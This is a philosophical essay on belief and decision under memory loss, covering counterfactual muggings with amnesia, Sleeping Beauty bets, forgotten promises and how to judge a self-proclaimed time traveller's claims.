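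Schwarz disagrees in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. He thinks Arntzenius relies on the principle that what you should believe depends only on your present evidence. Schwarz prefers a weaker principle, on which evidence you have since lost can also count. He imagines two robots that collect tennis balls. One stores the position of a basket and keeps that record until it detects something to the contrary. The other replaces its record at every moment with what its sensors detect, so it loses track of the basket whenever it turns round. The first robot is much better at the job, and Schwarz doubts that it is irrational. He accepts that you shouldn't infer from your memories that you came by the mountains. But you were already certain, and nothing you have learned since bears on the question, so he thinks you may stay certain.

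A reader asked why the first robot's register contents don't count as its present evidence. If they do, the robot example doesn't distinguish the two principles. The LessWrong post *Person moments make sense of anthropics* also avoids giving lost evidence special status. It treats your past self's beliefs as one more source of information, which you should discount if forced memory loss has weakened your connection to that self.

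If Schwarz is right, someone whose coin landed tails may remain certain of it and keep her $100 even when m is 1. But someone whose coin landed heads, and whose memory the visitor replaced with one of an uneventful year, will feel just as certain of tails. She will also refuse to pay, so she won't find $10,000 in her account. Before the toss, a general habit of staying certain therefore has an expected value of $0, while a habit of falling back to a credence of 1/2 has an expected value of $4,900.

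In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz finds this conflict in belief alone, with no money at stake. He supposes that you can choose in advance how confident to be once you pass through the gate, but that your new belief about the journey can't depend on your old one. If you choose before the toss and want your belief to be as accurate as possible, you should plan to be 50% confident of each path. If you choose once you are on the mountain path, you should plan to remain certain that you came through the mountains.

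To make the two answers exact, suppose your penalty is the square of the difference between your confidence in the mountains and the truth, which is 1 if you came that way and 0 if you didn't. Before the toss, a plan to be certain of the mountains has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a plan to be 50% confident has a penalty of 0.25 on either path. On the mountain path, certainty has no penalty and 50% confidence still has a penalty of 0.25. As in the mugging, the best plan before the toss is one you know you will regret as soon as you see the result.

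Schwarz isn't troubled by the reversal, because decisions that are rational given some information are often irrational given more. He suggests that an ideal believer would keep her knowledge of the path, while a merely rational one, judged from a standpoint before any evidence, would lose it. In a later paper on agents who are bound to lose information, *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), he argues that fallback norms apply when an agent can't meet the ideal ones. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that Schwarz's new defence of the halfer position in the Sleeping Beauty problem fails.

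When money is at stake, falling back to a probability of 1/2 seems the better response. Someone who stays certain of tails may be right, but she would also stay certain if she were wrong.

### Amnesia during the game

Memory loss causes a different problem when it affects how many times you choose. In the LessWrong post *Sleeping Beauty gets counterfactually mugged*, Stuart Armstrong changes the stakes and adds an amnesia drug. If the coin lands heads, Omega simulates you and pays you £260 if you would hand over £100 when asked. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for the £100. It gives you £50 in compensation if you refuse. If you pay, it gives you the drug, which makes you forget the day, and asks you again the next morning.

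Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × £260 − 0.5 × £200 = £30, and committing to refuse is worth 0.5 × £50 = £25. Armstrong then repeats the calculation for someone who has just heard the request and doesn't know whether she is real or simulated. A payer may be the simulation, the real person on the first day or the real person on the second, and he gives each a probability of one third. Omega never asks a refuser twice, so she has only two possibilities.

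Paying: (£260 − £100 − £100)/3 = £20

Refusing: (£0 + £50)/2 = £25

So she would commit in advance to paying, but refusing looks better when Omega asks. A causal reasoner may pay Nesov's Omega because she suspects that she is a simulation, but here that suspicion seems to lead her away from the best policy.

Commenters traced the problem to the number of decisions. A payer makes one decision on heads and two on tails, an average of 1.5, and £20 × 1.5 is £30. A refuser makes one decision either way, so her figure stays at £25. Someone in the thread replied that you face only one decision when Omega asks, so you have no reason to multiply.

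Another commenter's variant suggests that this reply is wrong. Omega drops the £50 compensation and charges payers £125 each day instead of £100. Payers and refusers are now both £50 worse off on tails, so in advance paying is worth £5 and refusing is worth nothing. But Armstrong's second calculation now favours paying, at £3.33 against £0 for refusing. A loss that falls equally on payers and refusers can't be a reason to switch from refusing to paying. The calculation goes wrong because it compares an average over three requests with an average over two. If Omega instead asked for £20 on each of ten days, paying would still be worth £30 in advance, but the average over the eleven possible requests would fall to about £5.45.

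Armstrong later proposed an "anthropic decision theory" for puzzles of this kind. He holds that a few principles are enough to settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision is fully specified. He claims that following his theory brings certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory.

A simpler game from the forum discussions shows the same danger. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you guess the result and then take a pill that makes you forget the guess. Whichever way it landed, you then make a final guess, and you win $1 if that guess is right. Always guessing heads and always guessing tails each win half the time. But when asked to guess, you might reason that two of the three possible guesses occur on heads, and wrongly conclude that heads is the better bet.

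Whether this tempts you depends on how you combine beliefs with decisions. A causal thirder, who gives each of the three guesses a probability of 1/3, notices that the early guess on heads wins nothing, and is correctly indifferent. An evidential thirder wrongly prefers heads, valuing it at 67 cents and tails at 33, because she treats her present guess as a sign of what she will guess at the end. A causal halfer wrongly prefers tails, because she gives the final guess on heads a probability of only 1/4 and the guess on tails 1/2. An evidential halfer is indifferent, but she too loses on Conitzer's more elaborate bets. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* cites a proof by Halpern (2006) that thirders can also lose for certain, and argues that a halfer's losses in such bets don't show that she is irrational.

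The case of last year's coin avoids this trouble because the collector asks you exactly once, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Forgetting changes what you know, but you still choose only once.

In the "alien abduction edition" of *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega kidnaps you and an alien, and tosses a coin to decide which of you gets to choose what happens. You win the toss. You can either let the alien die and go home, or lose an arm so that both of you go home. Omega wipes the survivors' memories in either case. You know nothing about the alien's values or what it would have chosen.

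The post calls this an "incorrect" reading of the mugging, and its commenters explained why. Nothing in the story makes your fate depend on what you would have done had the coin landed the other way, so you are only deciding whether to give up an arm for a stranger. Your fate would depend on it if Omega added that the alien would choose exactly as you do. A policy of sparing the other captive would then give you an even chance of losing an arm, and a policy of killing would give you an even chance of dying.

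Omega wipes your memories after you choose, so you know how the coin landed when you decide. The wipe therefore doesn't make this a counterfactual mugging either. It only removes guilt, gratitude and reputation from the calculation.

### A promise you don't remember

Suppose a stranger tells you that before last year's coin toss you promised to pay him $100 if the coin landed tails, and that you have since forgotten. If he is right, you made an actual promise to another person, so the doubts about whether you can bind yourself don't arise.

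Forgetting a promise doesn't seem to cancel it. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, assumes that we create a promissory obligation by communicating the intention of hereby undertaking it. If you communicated that intention last year, you did so whether or not you remember it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aquinas the view that a promise is essentially an act of binding oneself. Forgetting doesn't undo that act either. If the obligation comes instead from the expectations you raised, the stranger still has them. He could decide to release you, but your forgetting isn't a decision by him. Similarly, someone who forgets an injury after a blow to the head hasn't forgiven the person who caused it.

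Forgetting can still excuse you, since it would be hard to blame you for not paying if nobody had reminded you. You lose that excuse once you have good reason to believe you promised, and you never had it if you took a drug to forget the promise and escape the debt. If the stranger erased your memory himself, he has little reason to complain when you ask for proof.

You may have to decide while you are still unsure whether you made the promise. Liberman (2020) notes that philosophers widely accept that promises create *pro tanto* obligations, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. Suppose you would regard breaking a genuine promise to this man as equivalent to losing $1,000. You should then pay him the $100 if you are more than 10% confident that you made the promise. His word alone shouldn't make you that confident, because he gains $100 if you believe him,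 and anyone could tell you the same story. A signed note, a witness, or a detail you would have told only someone you trusted would be better evidence.

One commenter proposed solving Armstrong's puzzle with a promise. If the deal is worth £30 and refusing is worth £25, you should agree to the deal at the start and then keep your word without recalculating each morning. Omega's drug removes only the memory of the first day, so you would still remember agreeing. Someone objected that game theorists give no weight to promises that nobody can enforce. The reply was that real people don't leave for a distant galaxy after one transaction, and that breaking promises whenever it looks useful has its own disadvantages. But Omega does leave, so the reply doesn't answer the objection in Omega's case.

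### A visitor who remembers your choice

A visitor's memory also matters if he is your later self, because he remembers deciding and doesn't need to have watched you or read about you. Sorensen argues in *Time traveler confirms five minute hypothesis!* that norms follow personal time, roughly the time a traveller's own wristwatch measures. Your later self paid the $100 long before he set out, by his watch, but the payment is still in your future. If Sorensen is right, your later self has kept the promise and you haven't yet, even though his visit comes before the payment on the calendar.

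Your later self's memory may be wrong. Suppose somebody else supplies the $10,000, and your later self hands it over today if he remembers paying $100 next week. He never forgets a payment, but if you refuse, he falsely remembers paying with probability f. Planning to pay is worth $9,900 and planning to refuse is worth f × $10,000, so refusing is better only if f is above 99%. He can therefore be a good enough predictor for you to do better by paying, even if he has a strong tendency to misremember refusing as paying.

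If nobody else supplies the money, the reward is in effect a loan to yourself. You receive $10,000 today and must hand over $10,000 when you make the journey, so your only profit is what you earn with the money in between. At 5% interest for twenty years, $10,000 grows to about $26,500, which leaves you with $16,500 after you hand over the reward. Any $100 that your later self collects from you will also be his to spend, and so eventually yours.

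### Albert and the stranger

Before you rely on what your later self remembers, you have to decide whether he really is your later self. In *Predictable Time Travelers*, Schwarz describes Albert, who travels from 2015 to 1995 and tells his younger self about the next twenty years of his life. Young Albert will quit smoking, have a traffic accident at a certain time and place, and work hard in a laboratory to build a time machine. All of this happens. It seems strange that Albert never avoids the accident. It also seems foolish that he works so hard, since he has already met his older self and might as well stay in bed and watch television.

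Schwarz thinks the puzzle comes from telling the story in the wrong order. In 1995, Albert knows only that a man has climbed out of a strange machine and made some claims. The man may or may not be his future self, and his predictions may be false either way. Albert wants to become a time traveller, and if the predictions come true, the man is probably his future self, since an impostor would be unlikely to know so much. So Albert decides to do what the man predicted. He remains free to stop after fifteen years. If he did, nothing strange would happen, but the man would turn out to have been an impostor, a liar or someone with a poor memory.

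In *Albert is a One-Boxer*, Schwarz criticises Albert's reasoning. If you predict that I will raise my left hand at this moment next year, and I raise it without having heard your prediction, that is some evidence that you have an unusual source of information. If I heard you and raised my hand to make you right, it is no evidence of that. By trying to fulfil the predictions, Albert makes them more likely to come true, but he also makes their coming true weaker evidence that the man is a time traveller. Schwarz thinks the two effects cancel out, so Albert's decision does not change the chance that the man is a time traveller.

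An example with numbers, constructed here, shows how they cancel. Suppose Albert gives the man a 1% chance of being genuine, and the man predicts an event that an impostor would guess correctly half the time. If Albert does nothing to influence the event, a correct prediction raises the chance to

0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%,

and an incorrect one lowers it to zero. If Albert makes sure that the event happens, the prediction is bound to be correct and the chance stays at 1%. Averaged over the possible results, it is 1% either way.

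But this argument assumes that whether Albert tries is unrelated to whether the man is genuine. In the original story, the older Albert also says that the younger one will never try to falsify the predictions. If the visitor is genuine and remembers correctly, the younger Albert won't try. Suppose Albert is 50% likely to go to the laboratory if the man is an impostor. Going then raises the chance that the man is genuine to about 2%, and staying in bed lowers it to zero. If Albert would value having met a real time traveller at $1 million, going is worth about $19,800 to him if he reasons evidentially, far more than a day of television. Schwarz's criticism is therefore right about the traffic accident, but not about the predictions of Albert's own choices.

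Schwarz also constructs a version in which following the predictions is clearly good evidence that the stranger is genuine. A Foundation for Rewarding Predictable Behaviour sends out strangers, some of whom are time travellers and some of whom are guessing. It sends the real ones to people who are likely to do as the strangers say. Of those who follow the predictions, 99% had a genuine time traveller. Albert would rather watch television, which is worth $10 to him, but a real time traveller would be worth $1 million to him. This is Newcomb's problem, with the television in place of the transparent box. An evidential reasoner goes to the laboratory, and a causal one stays in bed because the Foundation has already chosen the stranger.

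The original Albert may be overlooking a causal reason to work. If the man is his future self, he exists as a time traveller partly because Albert builds the machine. Schwarz applies this to research in general. If people stepped out of strange machines in 1935, we can't change that, but our research may determine whether they were later stages of us or freaks of physics that merely resembled us.

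A stranger who says he remembers you paying him $100 puts you in a similar position. If you pay, he is more likely to be genuine, and if you refuse, he is an impostor or has misremembered. But paying doesn't make him genuine, so unless it also earns you a reward, you would be spending $100 only for good news about him. An impostor would say the same thing, and with the numbers above, about 98 of every 100 people who paid would have paid an impostor.

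### What should convince you

The 1% that Albert starts with is generous. In *Time Travel, Parahistory and Hume* (1987), Roy Sorensen imagines travelling back in time to visit David Hume and telling him about the journey. Sorensen fears that Hume wouldn't believe him, because Hume's reasons for rejecting reports of miracles apply equally to reports of time travel. Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, distinguishes two readings of those reasons. On the first, the rarity of miracles is strong evidence against any report of one, but better evidence could outweigh it. On the second, our uniform experience of the laws of nature is decisive, so no testimony could establish a miracle. Rockwood thinks both arguments fail. The second is especially doubtful for time travel, which general relativity doesn't rule out.

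On the first reading, we can estimate how much evidence you need. Suppose you think that one in a billion people who claim to be time travellers is genuine, and a stranger who makes this claim offers to call some coin tosses in advance. Each correct call doubles the odds that he is genuine, so after thirty in a row he is about as likely to be genuine as not. But this assumes that he is either genuine or guessing. If one claimant in a million is a conjuror who can control the tosses, then after thirty correct calls the chance that he is genuine is only about 0.1%, and more tosses will barely raise it. You need a test that a conjuror would fail, such as predicting an earthquake or next month's share prices. By Schwarz's reasoning, you should also avoid testing him on anything that you might bring about yourself.

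Alasdair Richmond suggests that artefacts from the future, as well as predictions, might support a time traveller's claims. If the visitor says he is your later self, he could tell you a secret you have never shared. That would show that he has access to your memories up to now, but a mind-reader might have that too. The memory that matters to the choice is of whether you paid, and you can't check it because you haven't decided yet.

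*Time Travel Testimony and the 'John Titor' Fiasco* (2010) discusses someone who began posting online around 1998, later under the name John Titor, that he had come from 2036 to fetch an IBM 5100 computer from 1975. He never appeared in public. He wrote that the millennium bug was a disaster in which people froze to death on the highways, that the Olympics stopped after 2004, and that the United States would soon be in a civil war. Beijing held the Olympics in 2008. If history is fixed, Titor was wrong about the future. A defender could reply that he came from a different branch of history, where the Games did stop. But then any correct predictions would have told us little about our own future either, and a visitor from another branch can't know from memory whether you will pay in this one.

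The collector who asks about last year's coin needs less evidence than Titor did, because the stakes favour her. Let g be your confidence that her whole story is true, and suppose that on heads the visitor always erases your memory. If the story is false, you lose $100. If it is true, you have an even chance of having $10,000 in the account. Paying is better when g × 0.5 × $10,000 exceeds $100, so g only has to be above 2%. But someone who starts at one in a billion is far below 2%, and the collector's story includes an excuse for having no evidence, since you would have forgotten the visit. A letter from the bank confirming that the account exists would be much more persuasive. But the visitor opened an account only if the coin landed heads and he had seen you pay, so once you had the letter you would know that the coin landed heads.
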